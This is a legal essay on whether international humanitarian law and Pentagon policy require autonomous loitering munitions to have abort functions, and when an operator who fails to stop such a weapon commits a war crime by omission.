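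It helps much less when the operator trusts the software too much. If the operator has come to rely on the software and recognises only half the buses, the munition in version A hits the bus 40% of the time, more often than the munition in version B did with an alert and sceptical operator. The American delegation to the UN expert group said, in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the weapon's recommendations exercises little or no judgment. The crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide to fire, but the system and their training led them to that decision.

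## The duty to call off an attack, and whether weapons must be built to be stoppable

The Patriots and the Gettysburg fired on friendly military aircraft. International humanitarian law leaves such accidents mostly to each army's own rules, but it does protect a civilian bus. The central rule for anyone able to stop a strike is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) treats the article's rules on precautions in attack as customary law, which binds all states.

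Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack in three cases: when it becomes "apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that the target has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the likely civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Jensen discusses only the third case, in which the proportionality calculation changes. The strike on the bus falls under the first.

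A suspended attack can resume after a check, while a cancelled attack is over. An abort command can suspend or cancel an attack, but if the munition locks on to the same bus again, the operator has at most suspended the attack and must intervene again.

### Who must act, and on what information

Article 57's rules on verifying targets and choosing weapons bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The article does not specify who has the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. That duty is naturally read as covering whoever is carrying out the attack, including an operator who had no part in planning it. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people who have "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack.

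On the British reading, the operator in version B has the duty, but the operator in version D, whose link is jammed, does not. An operator who needs permission from battalion headquarters to abort has no authority to cancel, so the duty falls on headquarters, though the operator must still call headquarters. Jensen cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert group's restatement of the law on cyber operations, which applies the verification rule to planners and decision-makers but does not excuse others from taking appropriate steps if they learn that a target may be protected. In one of the manual's examples, an operator monitoring a target network must report any material change to the commander as soon as possible. By the same logic, a lookout who sees buses using the road would have to report them.

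Jensen reads "plan or decide" as covering commanders at every level and people in research, production, review and approval, which he thinks leaves no accountability gap. The drafting history supports only part of this reading. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, the Swiss delegation complained that the phrase could give junior personnel a responsibility that belonged to higher ranks. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, most delegations nonetheless wanted a single provision that would also cover junior officers in close combat. Extending the duty to engineers is much harder to justify, because an engineer may never hear of the attack on the bus, let alone decide on it.

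The Protocol does not define "apparent". The word seems to require less than certainty, but a bare possibility of error can't be enough, because almost every attack carries one. It is also unclear to whom the error must be apparent. If the operator's console shows only a map symbol for an armoured vehicle, the error is not apparent to the operator, even though the munition's camera clearly shows a bus.

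People already attack targets they cannot see. Jensen retells a scenario by the scholar Merel Ekelhof in which an F-16 pilot bombs an enemy position in bad weather. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already checked the target, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot neither gathers intelligence nor does any legal analysis. Ekelhof uses the case to show that armed forces distribute control over an attack among many people. It also shows a weakness in the duty to cancel, because the duty will arise less often when the person carrying out an attack can see less.

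Article 57(1) partly makes up for this by requiring "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. The Tallinn experts took "constant" to mean that the people involved need situational awareness at all times, including after the planning stage. An army that could show its operators the video but gives them only a symbol would therefore have trouble arguing that the mistake never became apparent.

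Article 57 uses the word "feasible" in the duties to verify targets and choose weapons, but not in the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes it in that duty too, so that each party must do "everything feasible" to call off the attack. A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military.

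The difference disappears when stopping is impossible, since no rule can oblige an operator to do what the equipment does not allow. It could matter when stopping is possible but risky. Suppose the operator can save the bus only by sending a transmission that would reveal the operator's position to enemy artillery. The treaty text, read literally, requires the operator to send it. A feasibility test lets the operator weigh that danger against the lives on the bus.

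### After launch

Nothing in the text ends the duty at launch. Jensen writes that the person directing an attack must keep applying the law until the moment of launch, and that some attacks, such as firing a missile or a field gun, cannot be cancelled once triggered. That limit comes from how those weapons work. When controllers can still redirect a missile in flight, as they can with recent Tomahawks, the attack is still under way and can be suspended. The better view is that the duty lasts until the abort window closes and a command would no longer have an effect.

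For a loitering munition, it would also be odd for the duty to end at launch, when there is no bus and the munition has no particular target. Whether the attack begins at launch and continues while the munition searches, or begins only at lock-on, the operator's 30 seconds in version B fall within it, so the operator has to use them.

In version C, no operator can respond to a lock-on warning within 5 seconds, but a lookout might report civilian traffic 10 minutes earlier. From then on it may be apparent that the munition is likely to meet vehicles it cannot reliably tell apart from its targets, and the operator could suspend the whole search. With such a short abort window, the practical opportunity to comply with the duty to call off the attack therefore comes before the lock-on warning. Version E has no stop function, so even the lookout's report comes too late unless the army can clear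 the road.

### The argument that the law already requires an abort function

No article of the Protocol mentions abort commands or kill switches. The argument that IHL requires them anyway runs as follows:

1. Attackers must call off an attack once they find that it is unlawful.
2. They must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, including when they choose a weapon.
3. An abort function is often feasible, as the Switchblade and the Tomahawk show.
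4. So, where it is feasible, states must fit one and commanders must choose weapons that have one.

Jensen writes that all autonomous weapon systems must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, and that this is "at least in part a design requirement" for reviewers to test. He takes this position even though he denies that IHL requires human judgment in selecting and attacking targets, and argues that precautions are no obstacle to autonomous weapons.

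The mechanism he has in mind could act on evidence from outside or on evidence the weapon develops itself, so it need not be a button. Version E could arguably pass if its software kept re-examining the target and broke off the attack when the match weakened. Such self-correction is possible in principle. The British inquiry into the Tornado thought that the Patriot's software would probably have corrected its mistake if the crew had waited. But in version E, the software that mistook the bus for an armoured vehicle would also have to detect the error, and nobody outside could help.

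The weak point in the argument is the inference that a duty to call off unlawful attacks implies a duty to be able to call them off. Armies have always used weapons that they could not recall, and states accept shells and simple missiles as lawful. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, trace the problem back to the first human who threw a rock in anger. If the duty required every weapon to have an abort function, nearly all artillery would be illegal, which no state believes.

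A narrower version of the argument survives this objection. A crew firing an ordinary shell has already chosen the target, and little time passes before impact. In the bus case, the munition selects its target after launch, perhaps long after. Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition that hunts enemy radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a source that Jensen cites. The crew's knowledge of the area at launch may be of little use by the end of such a flight.

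A longer search greatly increases the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that six civilian vehicles an hour use the road and that the software mistakes one in a hundred of them for an armoured vehicle. If the munition searches for one minute, the chance of a mistaken lock-on is about 0.1%. If it searches for nine hours, 54 civilian vehicles pass, and the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%, unless the munition finds a real target first. So a rule that permits shells even though they cannot be recalled does not automatically permit a munition like this one with the same limitation.

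Even so, the narrower argument doesn't show that a weapon needs an abort function in particular. An army could reduce the same risk by limiting the munition's search to ten minutes instead of nine hours, or by sending it to a stretch of front with no civilian traffic. IHL requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and an abort function is one of several they could choose. An abort function becomes hard to replace when the army insists on a long search in a place where civilians may appear.

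### The weapons at hand

The other reply is that feasibility depends on the circumstances at the time, including which weapons a unit has. A platoon whose only munitions are version E cannot choose version B. This is a sound defence of the platoon's commander, but the Protocol also prohibits attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. If version E cannot distinguish buses from armoured vehicles well enough on a busy road, the commander has to use it somewhere else or not at all, even if the platoon has no other munitions.

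Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack. This favours version B if the platoon has both versions, the radio link is good and version B would do the military job equally well. Under heavy jamming, version B behaves like version D, so choosing it gains little. The commander would then do better to shrink the search area or post an observer on the road.

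This provision, however, concerns "incidental" harm to civilians. The munition hits the bus as its target, so a strict reader could say that the deaths are not incidental and the provision doesn't apply. The argument would then have to rest on the neighbouring duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. That duty is probably enough, because an operator with live video and a working abort command is one means of verification.

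It is more doubtful whether the law also covers the government's earlier decision to buy only version E. Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide on attacks and, more generally, to "military operations", which the ICRC's commentary describes as movements, manoeuvres and other activities carried out with a view to combat. Buying munitions in peacetime does not fit that description well. The lawyers Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, quoted by Jensen, nevertheless argue that the duty of constant care would require armed forces to design autonomous vehicles with civilian safety in mind, for example so that an aircraft does not crash into civilian property when its communication link fails. If that duty applies to an unarmed supply drone, it presumably applies to a munition with a warhead too.

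Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers are best placed to notice a missing stop function, and they can ask how long the abort window is and what happens when the link fails. But Article 36 sets no design standard. Reviewers apply whatever the rest of the law requires, so if Article 57 does not require an abort function, they cannot reject version E merely because it lacks one.

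Reviewers can attach conditions. A sensible review might approve version E for use against warships far from shipping lanes but not over roads open to civilians. Reviewers would also have to review the weapon again if it changed. Jensen accepts that systems that adapt or learn on the battlefield need follow-up reviews. A software update that cut the abort window from 30 seconds to 5 should also count as a change that requires one. Jensen concedes that states do not always observe the review duty strictly.

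Current IHL therefore does not require every weapon to be stoppable, but it does require people to use a stop function they have, and to choose a weapon with one when that is feasible and would spare civilians.

### What the Pentagon requires

Several provisions of Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, go further than the treaty. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must stop or seek the operator's input, as the 2012 directive also required. The interface must clearly show operators how to activate and deactivate the system's functions and give them transparent feedback on its status. The department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, which the directive applies to weapons, call for the ability "to disengage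 or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior."

The provision on ending engagements would probably not save the bus. The munition is in the right area at the right time, and according to its own data the vehicle ahead is a legitimate target, so nothing triggers it to stop. The feedback requirement is more useful in version D, where a console that failed to show the jamming would not meet it.

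The ethical principle may not be a general ban on version E, though it can look like one. The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon, which implies that the Pentagon might field others without an override. A commander could also "deactivate" a deployed system by grounding the remaining munitions after the first one had hit a bus and killed its passengers, which would protect only people who might be hit later.

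The U.S. Department of Defense directive also exempts some operator-supervised weapons from special approval, which requires a review by three senior officials before formal development and another by three before fielding. The exempt weapons fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend staffed bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed uncrewed ones. The munition in version B is not exempt, despite its 30-second window, because it searches for targets along a road. Adding an abort function to that kind of weapon does not remove the need for these reviews.

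In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The general design requirements still apply, but fewer people check whether they have been met. Outsiders cannot easily check either. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

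### The revision ordered in June 2026

All of this is internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by September 3. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 provisions may no longer be in force.

The memorandum requires AI for national security to be "controllable", meaning that people can watch what a system does and what results from it, and can correct it when necessary. It gives no specific instruction on abort commands. If the Pentagon copied the definition of "controllable" into the directive and applied it to each munition in flight, version E would fail, and version D would fail while the jamming lasted. That would be a stronger requirement than the 2023 text. If it were enough to correct the software between missions, the definition would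 add almost nothing.

Other parts of the memorandum could have the opposite effect. The White House wants to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official with a deadline could see a long test of whether operators can stop a weapon in time as such a barrier. It also wants contracts or other measures to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This rules out a secret kill switch controlled by the manufacturer but does not affect one controlled by the armed forces.

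That clause followed a public dispute over who may limit military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action in February and March 2026 against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

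The part of the memorandum about adversaries may unintentionally discourage designers from making munitions abort when they lose their link. An enemy can defeat such a munition by jamming it, so a designer who took the wording seriously could conclude that the weapon should continue its attack without the link, which would turn a safe failure into version D. The text does not require that conclusion, but a revised directive would need to address it.

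Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He credited the 2023 directive with making sure that weapons "allow for termination" and warned that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, in the hope that an allied country would respond by restricting American access to its bases or airspace. He asked about safeguards, allies and civilian harm, but did not ask specifically whether operators would keep the ability to stop a weapon.

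It is also hard to decide which part of a system needs the abort switch. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If one such program directs 50 munitions and each has its own abort button, the program could still send another munition at the same target after an operator aborts the first.

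The Pentagon is organising to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for a new command to reach initial operating capability. The command's approved mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Jam-resistant links and enough trained operators to watch every munition are expensive, so cost will affect which stop functions planners consider feasible.

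### International commitments and the negotiations

The United States has also promoted a milder form of its own rule abroad. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of states have endorsed. Under the declaration, endorsing states should put safeguards in place against failures of military AI, such as the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating the system. The declaration has no legal force, and deactivation is only an example of a safeguard, so a state could endorse it and still field version E if it relied on another safeguard.

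The UN expert group's 2023 report similarly recommended that states, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Such limits reduce the damage an unstoppable munition can do, and would reduce it greatly on the invented figures above, but they do not let anyone intervene once the munition has locked on to a bus.

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026 without authorising the negotiations on a binding treaty that some governments had hoped for. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the convention works by consensus and that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The delegates instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate an international instrument". They put off deciding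 whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

The American delegation favoured voluntary norms, and an earlier statement of the US view, quoted by Jensen, helps to explain why. In 2019 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually. He thought human control could help an army distinguish targets and protect civilians, but should not be an end in itself. On this view, an abort function is worth having when it reduces harm, and a general duty to install one could stigmatise weapons that are more accurate than people. The Patriot's record gives some support to this argument, because its supervisors often failed to correct the machine. The argument is less persuasive for version B, where a competent operator could save the bus.

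Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited its 2024 working paper that called for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. States agree that existing law applies, but whether that law requires weapons to be built to be stoppable depends on the disputed argument from Article 57. A state that considers the present rules sufficient therefore still has to explain whether they allow version E.

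Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama lead the states that want a binding protocol. Most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The coalition called the outcome a diluted mandate. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended it as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks.

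The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules, according to Jurist. Its own proposal is unusually direct about stopping weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended rules on human-machine interaction that would ensure effective supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". The word "timely" would exclude version C, with its 5-second window, as well as version E. A rule requiring only that someone be able to deactivate the weapon would allow version C.

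The drafters will have to settle that wording under the consensus rule, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028. Any protocol would bind only the states that join it.

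## Failing to stop the weapon as a war crime

If an operator in version B sees the bus on the video and has time to press the abort button but does nothing, the operator has breached the duty to call off the attack. That breach is not in itself a war crime, because neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute makes it a crime to neglect precautions. Both treaties describe unlawful attacks as acts, namely launching or directing an attack or making civilians its object. To convict the operator, a court would have to treat doing nothing as a way of committing the attack.

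Marta Bo, an international criminal lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that courts can sometimes treat an operator's failure to stop a weapon as a war crime. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) imagines a weapon programmed to attack military targets such as tanks that attacks a bus full of civilians, and an operator who fails to intervene. Bo relies on commission by omission, the doctrine that a person can commit a crime normally defined as an act by failing to prevent harm that they had a legal duty and the ability to prevent. The Asser Institute (2023) compares the operator to someone who watches another person drown. The comparison works best if that person is a lifeguard, who has a legal duty to help, because a passer-by may have only a moral one.

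Her argument has four premises:

1. The operator has a legal duty to stop the attack.
2. The operator is able to stop it.
3. Stopping it would have prevented the harm.
4. The law allows a person to commit this crime by failing to act.

If all four are true and the operator has the required mental element, the operator has committed the war crime. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Bo argues that the ability to supervise, intervene and stop an attack is a "necessary pre-condition" of criminal responsibility in at least some situations. She therefore wants a treaty that obliges states to ensure human control.

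No court has ruled on whether failing to stop an autonomous weapon can be a war crime. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, reported that there had been no prosecutions for war crimes committed with such weapons. She expects omissions to become more important as people move from carrying out attacks to supervising them.

### Whether the operator has a duty

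Treaties mainly bind states, so it is not obvious that an operator can personally breach Article 57. In *Improper Omission*, a study of omissions in international criminal law, Roth (2019) reports that many scholars doubt whether the treaty rules behind these prosecutions impose duties on individuals, and consider the rules too loosely drafted to support a criminal conviction.

Bo answers first that Article 57 addresses the people who plan or decide on an attack, and that commentators read the duty to suspend as covering those who carry it out. She concedes that monitoring an attack may differ from carrying it out. She also answers, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that most states have put the same duties into national laws, military manuals or rules of engagement, which bind soldiers whether or not the treaty does.

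The leading judgment on omissions supports her on the first point. It is *Prosecutor v. Mile Mrkšić and Veselin Šljivančanin* (2009), an appeal before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). In November 1991 the Yugoslav army took prisoners of war from the hospital in Vukovar, Croatia, to a farm at Ovčara. Colonel Mrkšić ordered the military police guarding them to withdraw, and local forces and paramilitaries then killed them. Major Šljivančanin had been in charge of the evacuation. According to the court news agency SENSE, the appeal judges found that Mrkšić's order did not end Šljivančanin's duty to protect the prisoners.

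The judges held that an individual can be criminally responsible for breaching a duty imposed by the laws and customs of war. The IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining work, excerpts this holding in *Nature of the legal duty*. In 2010 the tribunal reviewed the case and overturned Šljivančanin's murder conviction because of new evidence about what he had known, but it left the legal tests in place.

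An army that holds prisoners has a specific duty to look after them, but the operator has never had anything to do with the bus passengers. Bo therefore uses the idea of a guarantor, a person whom the law makes answerable for preventing certain harms. Some guarantors must protect a particular person, as a jailer must, while others must control a source of danger, which may be a thing. The operator is the second kind, because the army has put the operator in charge of a dangerous machine. Control over a source of danger seems the better basis for the duty, since it requires no prior relationship with the victims.

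National military rules can show who holds that duty. International law does not specify how an army divides its work, so a court may need the unit's own orders to determine whether the operator, the shift supervisor or headquarters was responsible for watching the munition. The trial judges in Šljivančanin's case cited Yugoslav military regulations from 1988. Roth records the objection that liability would then vary from one army to another. This problem is smaller if a court takes the duty from Article 57 and uses national rules only to identify who held it. Soldiers can also fairly be expected to know their own army's rules.

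Being able to reach the abort button does not in itself create a duty to press it. After the Second World War an American tribunal tried Erhard Milch, a German field marshal, over medical experiments on prisoners, among other charges. It acquitted him on that charge because his duties concerned building and delivering aircraft, even though, by Roth's account, he had the power to stop the experiments. Roth thinks courts today would probably find this reasoning too formal, since circumstances alone may also create a duty. The soldier assigned to watch the munition would clearly have a duty to act, but a mechanic who happens to be repairing the next console when the bus appears would be a hard case.

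### What it means to be able to stop the attack

The 2009 judges held that a person is liable for an omission only if means were available to fulfil the duty. The IRMCT's *Omission* excerpts their reasoning, which requires the prosecution to prove beyond reasonable doubt what those means were. They cited a Rwandan case in which prosecutors had not indicated what the accused could have done.

In version B the prosecution could point to the abort button, but it would also have to show that the link worked, the munition would have responded and the operator had time to act. Under the time budget set out earlier, the operator must press the button within 26 seconds of lock-on, because sending the command and turning the munition take the last 4 seconds. In version C the warning comes too late for anyone to react, so the operator lacks the ability that the tribunal required, even with a perfect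 link.

A court should assess the operator's ability to stop the weapon separately for each attack. If two munitions lock on at once and the operator saves one vehicle, it may be impossible to save the other, and stopping the first attack does not prove that the operator could have stopped the second. Roth notes that international judges in a case about a prison camp refused to accept a lack of resources as a justification when "absolute legal standards" were at stake. But that should not make an operator liable for failing to press two buttons at once, because even a willing operator could not have done so.

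Suppose a lieutenant can see that the vehicle is a bus but orders the operator to let the strike continue. The operator no longer has the authority to abort but can still press the button. Šljivančanin had similarly lost formal authority over the military police, but the 2009 judges held that an officer may have to go beyond formal authority to counteract an illegal order, within the limits of the officer's capacity to act. They thought the troops might well have obeyed him. The operator is better placed to stop the strike, because the button works without anyone else's cooperation.

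The judges also recalled that soldiers must not obey orders that are manifestly illegal or that they know to be illegal. The lieutenant's order is illegal, and the operator knows why. By contrast, a standing order that reserves aborts to battalion headquarters is usually lawful and may prevent mistakes. An operator with time to call headquarters should do so. If no answer can come in time, the judges' reasoning suggests that the operator should abort anyway. This fits poorly with the British declaration on Article 57, under which an operator without authority to cancel could argue that there was no duty to do so.

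**Other ways to prevent the harm.** Under the tribunal's test, the available means can include more than the abort button. In version D, the operator might still be able to radio soldiers near the road and have them stop the bus. If that could have worked in time, the operator was able to prevent the harm. Being able only to report the problem is not enough. Roth describes how judges partially acquitted Zlatko Aleksovski, reasoning that he could only have reported poor detention conditions or resigned, and that neither would have helped the detainees.

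A draft article on omissions for the Rome Statute included wording, left in brackets by the negotiators, that would have limited liability to people who could act "without unreasonable risk of danger" to themselves or others. This would have helped an operator who could save the bus only by sending a signal that revealed the unit's position to enemy artillery. The final statute omits the article, so the operator would have to rely on other defences.

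An operator who sees only a map symbol can still press the button, so a lack of information is not clearly a lack of ability. But the specific duty to cancel has probably not arisen, because the error is not "apparent" to that operator. Bo nevertheless treats informed supervision as part of the control that makes blame fair. She quotes the scholars Sassòli and Quintin, who say that what counts is who has the practical possibility of taking precautions and "the necessary knowledge of risks". On either approach, a working button is not enough to make the operator liable if the screen provides too little information.

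### Proving that the button would have saved the bus

An omission leaves no physical trace leading to the harm, so a court can only ask what would have happened if the accused had acted. Roth calls this the hardest part of an omission case to prove. It is even harder when the accused could have responded in several ways, because the court may have to work out the likely effect of each. An abort, a kill switch and a call to headquarters could each have led to a different outcome for the bus.

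The tribunal often used a fairly lenient test. For aiding and abetting (helping another person commit a crime), the omission must have had a "substantial effect" on the crime. The prosecution does not have to prove that the accused would have prevented the crime by acting. In the *Popović* appeal of 2015, the judges explained that an omission has a substantial effect if the crime would have been "substantially less likely" had the accused acted.

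The difference matters when equipment is unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the munition is certain to hit the bus if the operator does nothing, but responds to an abort command seven times in ten. Pressing the button would have cut the risk to 30%, which surely makes the strike substantially less likely. But a prosecutor who had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that pressing it would have saved the bus would fail, unless data from the munition showed that it would have responded that time.

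The prosecutor probably could not use the lenient test, because aiding and abetting requires someone else to have committed the crime, and the munition cannot commit one. The soldier who launched it can be the main perpetrator only if he or she had the required mental element. If the soldier was honestly trying to hit armoured vehicles, the operator has not aided a crime, and the prosecutor has to charge the operator as the perpetrator.

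In 2004 the tribunal's appeal judges convicted Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, of inhuman treatment because he knew that detainees were being used as human shields and failed to stop it, although nobody had proved that he ordered it. The judges in Šljivančanin's case later stressed that Blaškić's conviction was not for aiding and abetting. It is therefore a precedent for Bo's view that a person can commit a war crime directly by doing nothing. But Blaškić had detainees to protect and troops who were exposing them to danger, so his situation differs from that of an operator watching a machine.

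Bo claims that causation and the mental element are easier to assess for omissions than for positive acts whose effects pass through an autonomous system. This looks optimistic beside Roth's account, partly because most of Roth's examples concern commanders and officials who did nothing for days or months while many other people committed crimes. In version B, the events to examine would last 30 seconds and involve one button and one bus. If the console kept a good record, causation might be easier to prove than in almost any of the tribunal's cases. Without such a record, the court would struggle to know whether the link had worked.

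### Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute

Whether a person can commit an unlawful attack by omission depends partly on which treaty a court applies. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches, the most serious violations of the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". Bo takes this to mean that acts and omissions can be equivalent. However, the article is an instruction to states and does not itself make anyone criminally liable. Bo notes that if a country's criminal law has no general rule on omissions, its constitution may determine whether its courts can rely on Article 86 directly.

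Under Article 85 of the Protocol, an unlawful attack is a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury. That requirement fits Bo's argument, because commission by omission is usually said to apply to crimes defined by a result. If passengers die, the court can ask whether the operator's failure to press the button led to their deaths. There is no grave breach of this kind if the munition hits an empty bus or causes only minor injuries, regardless of the operator's conduct.

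The Rome Statute defines the corresponding crimes by conduct, so a person who intentionally directs an attack against civilians commits a crime even if the weapon misses. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone died, but an omission is harder to fit into the definition. It is less natural to say that an operator directed an attack by doing nothing than that an operator let passengers die. Roth is less troubled by this than Bo is, and sees no reason in principle to exclude any type of crime from commission by omission.

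The statute also has no general rule on omissions. The draft article would have supplied one, covering people who had a legal obligation to prevent the result and people who had created the danger. The negotiators removed it in 1998, largely because France objected that its own law did not recognise such liability and that the rule would breach the principle of legality, which bars convictions for acts the law had not made criminal. Roth calls the removal a "missed opportunity" but denies that it banned liability for omissions. He points out that the statute uses the word "conduct", which can include inaction, and that its requirement of strict interpretation applies to the definitions of crimes, not to the general rules on who is responsible for them.

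Those arguments are respectable, but an operator's lawyer could reply with good reason that calling inaction "directing an attack" comes close to changing the definition of the crime, which the statute requires courts to interpret strictly. Premise 4 is therefore reasonably secure where a national court applies the Protocol and its own law recognises liability for omissions, but much weaker at the International Criminal Court.

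Knut Dörmann, who wrote a leading commentary on the statute's war crimes, takes a narrower view. As Bo summarises it, failing to take precautions does not by itself create criminal responsibility, and failing to suspend an unlawful attack is a war crime only insofar as it shows an intent to attack civilians. On this view, an operator could be guilty if he lets the munition continue because he wants the passengers dead, but not if he freezes or ignores a risk he has noticed. Bo worries that this leaves a large gap, because she expects most failures to stop these weapons to be reckless or negligent.

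The prosecutor must also choose the right offence. Bo thinks that errors in identifying targets will more often lead to indiscriminate attacks, which fail to distinguish between military and civilian targets, than to deliberate attacks on civilians. Neither treaty has a separate war crime covering all indiscriminate attacks, but the Yugoslavia tribunal and, more recently, the International Criminal Court have treated some as attacks against civilians. A prosecutor could therefore bring that charge for the attack on the bus, although the operator could still dispute the intent it requires.

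### Gaeta's account: the user performs the attack

Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law in Geneva, argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024) that the person who uses an autonomous weapon in an attack always performs the attack, even if the weapon strikes something that person never meant to hit. She regards the weapon as a tool, however sophisticated its software. On this view, the material element can be established without an omission.

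Her argument depends on dividing the material element into the act, which is directing, making or launching an attack, and the circumstance that makes the act criminal, for example that the object of the attack was civilian. The soldier who sends the munition after armoured vehicles performs the act, and when the software selects the bus, the circumstance is present too. The material element is met even though a malfunction brought about the circumstance, just as a gunner has still made an attack if a faulty shell lands on a village.

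A defendant might object that nobody "directed" an attack against the bus, because the only person involved was aiming at something else. Gaeta responds that the Elements of Crimes, which breaks the Rome Statute's offences into parts, lists directing an attack and the civilian object of that attack as separate elements. If "directed" already meant "aimed at", she argues, listing them separately would make little sense. The soldier's intended target belongs to the mental element.

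Gaeta also rejects the idea that the machine is the one acting. Gabriel Hallevy, a legal scholar, treats any movement of a machine as an act in criminal law, even when a person operates it by remote control. Gaeta counters with the more traditional theory that a criminal act is a bodily movement, or a failure to move, that comes from a person's will, which software does not have.

Bo's 2025 article cites Gaeta as saying it is unclear whether an attack caused by a system failure counts as the user's act. Gaeta raises that doubt but concludes that it does. The two accounts can be compatible, since a court could apply Gaeta's to the person who launches the weapon and Bo's to a person who only supervises it.

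One of Gaeta's own examples suggests why it might need both. An American court convicted a Tesla driver over a 2019 crash that killed two people while the car was on Autopilot. Gaeta uses the case to show that responsibility falls on the user, at least where the user has to supervise the system directly. But the driver's duty to stay vigilant was central to the case, and Bo's argument is about a duty to watch and intervene.

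Timing is a greater difficulty for Gaeta's account. When the soldier launches the munition, there is no bus and no reason to expect one. Twenty minutes later the soldier sees the bus on the screen and decides to let the munition hit it. The soldier therefore had no guilty mind when launching the weapon and formed one only later, while doing nothing. A court could treat the attack as one continuous act lasting until impact, which fits the view that an attack is still under way while somebody can call it off. Otherwise the court would have to base liability on an omission, even for the soldier who launched the weapon.

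Both accounts also assume that hitting the bus was unlawful. Abhimanyu Jain, another member of their project, argues that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not violate the ban on attacking civilians. Gaeta and Bo, in *Introduction*, are not fully convinced, because the text of the ban makes no exception for mistakes. If Jain is right, a soldier who launches after careful checks may have broken no rule. His argument does not help an operator who can see that the vehicle is a bus, because that operator is not mistaken about the target.

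Gaeta applies similar reasoning to states. Boutin argues that an attack is harder to attribute to a state when no operator can intervene, as in version E, because the link to human conduct becomes too weak. Gaeta replies that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do with any weapon they use, and that attribution does not require proof that a particular person caused the violation. The army's government would therefore be responsible for what happened to the bus in all five versions. SIPRI (2022), a Stockholm research institute, describes state and individual responsibility as complementary, so a state may still be responsible when no individual is guilty.

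### One soldier launches and another watches

The accounts differ most clearly when two people are involved. Suppose a sergeant launches the version B munition at 5:50 a.m., after checking that the road has been clear of civilian traffic. At 6:00 the sergeant hands the console to a corporal and goes to bed. At 6:20 the munition locks on to the bus. The corporal recognises the bus in time to press the button but does nothing, and the passengers die.

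On Gaeta's account the sergeant performed the attack. The material element is complete, but the sergeant neither knew nor intended that the munition would hit civilians, so a conviction for a crime requiring intent is very unlikely. On Bo's account the sergeant is not liable for an omission either, because the sergeant was asleep in another building and could not press the button.

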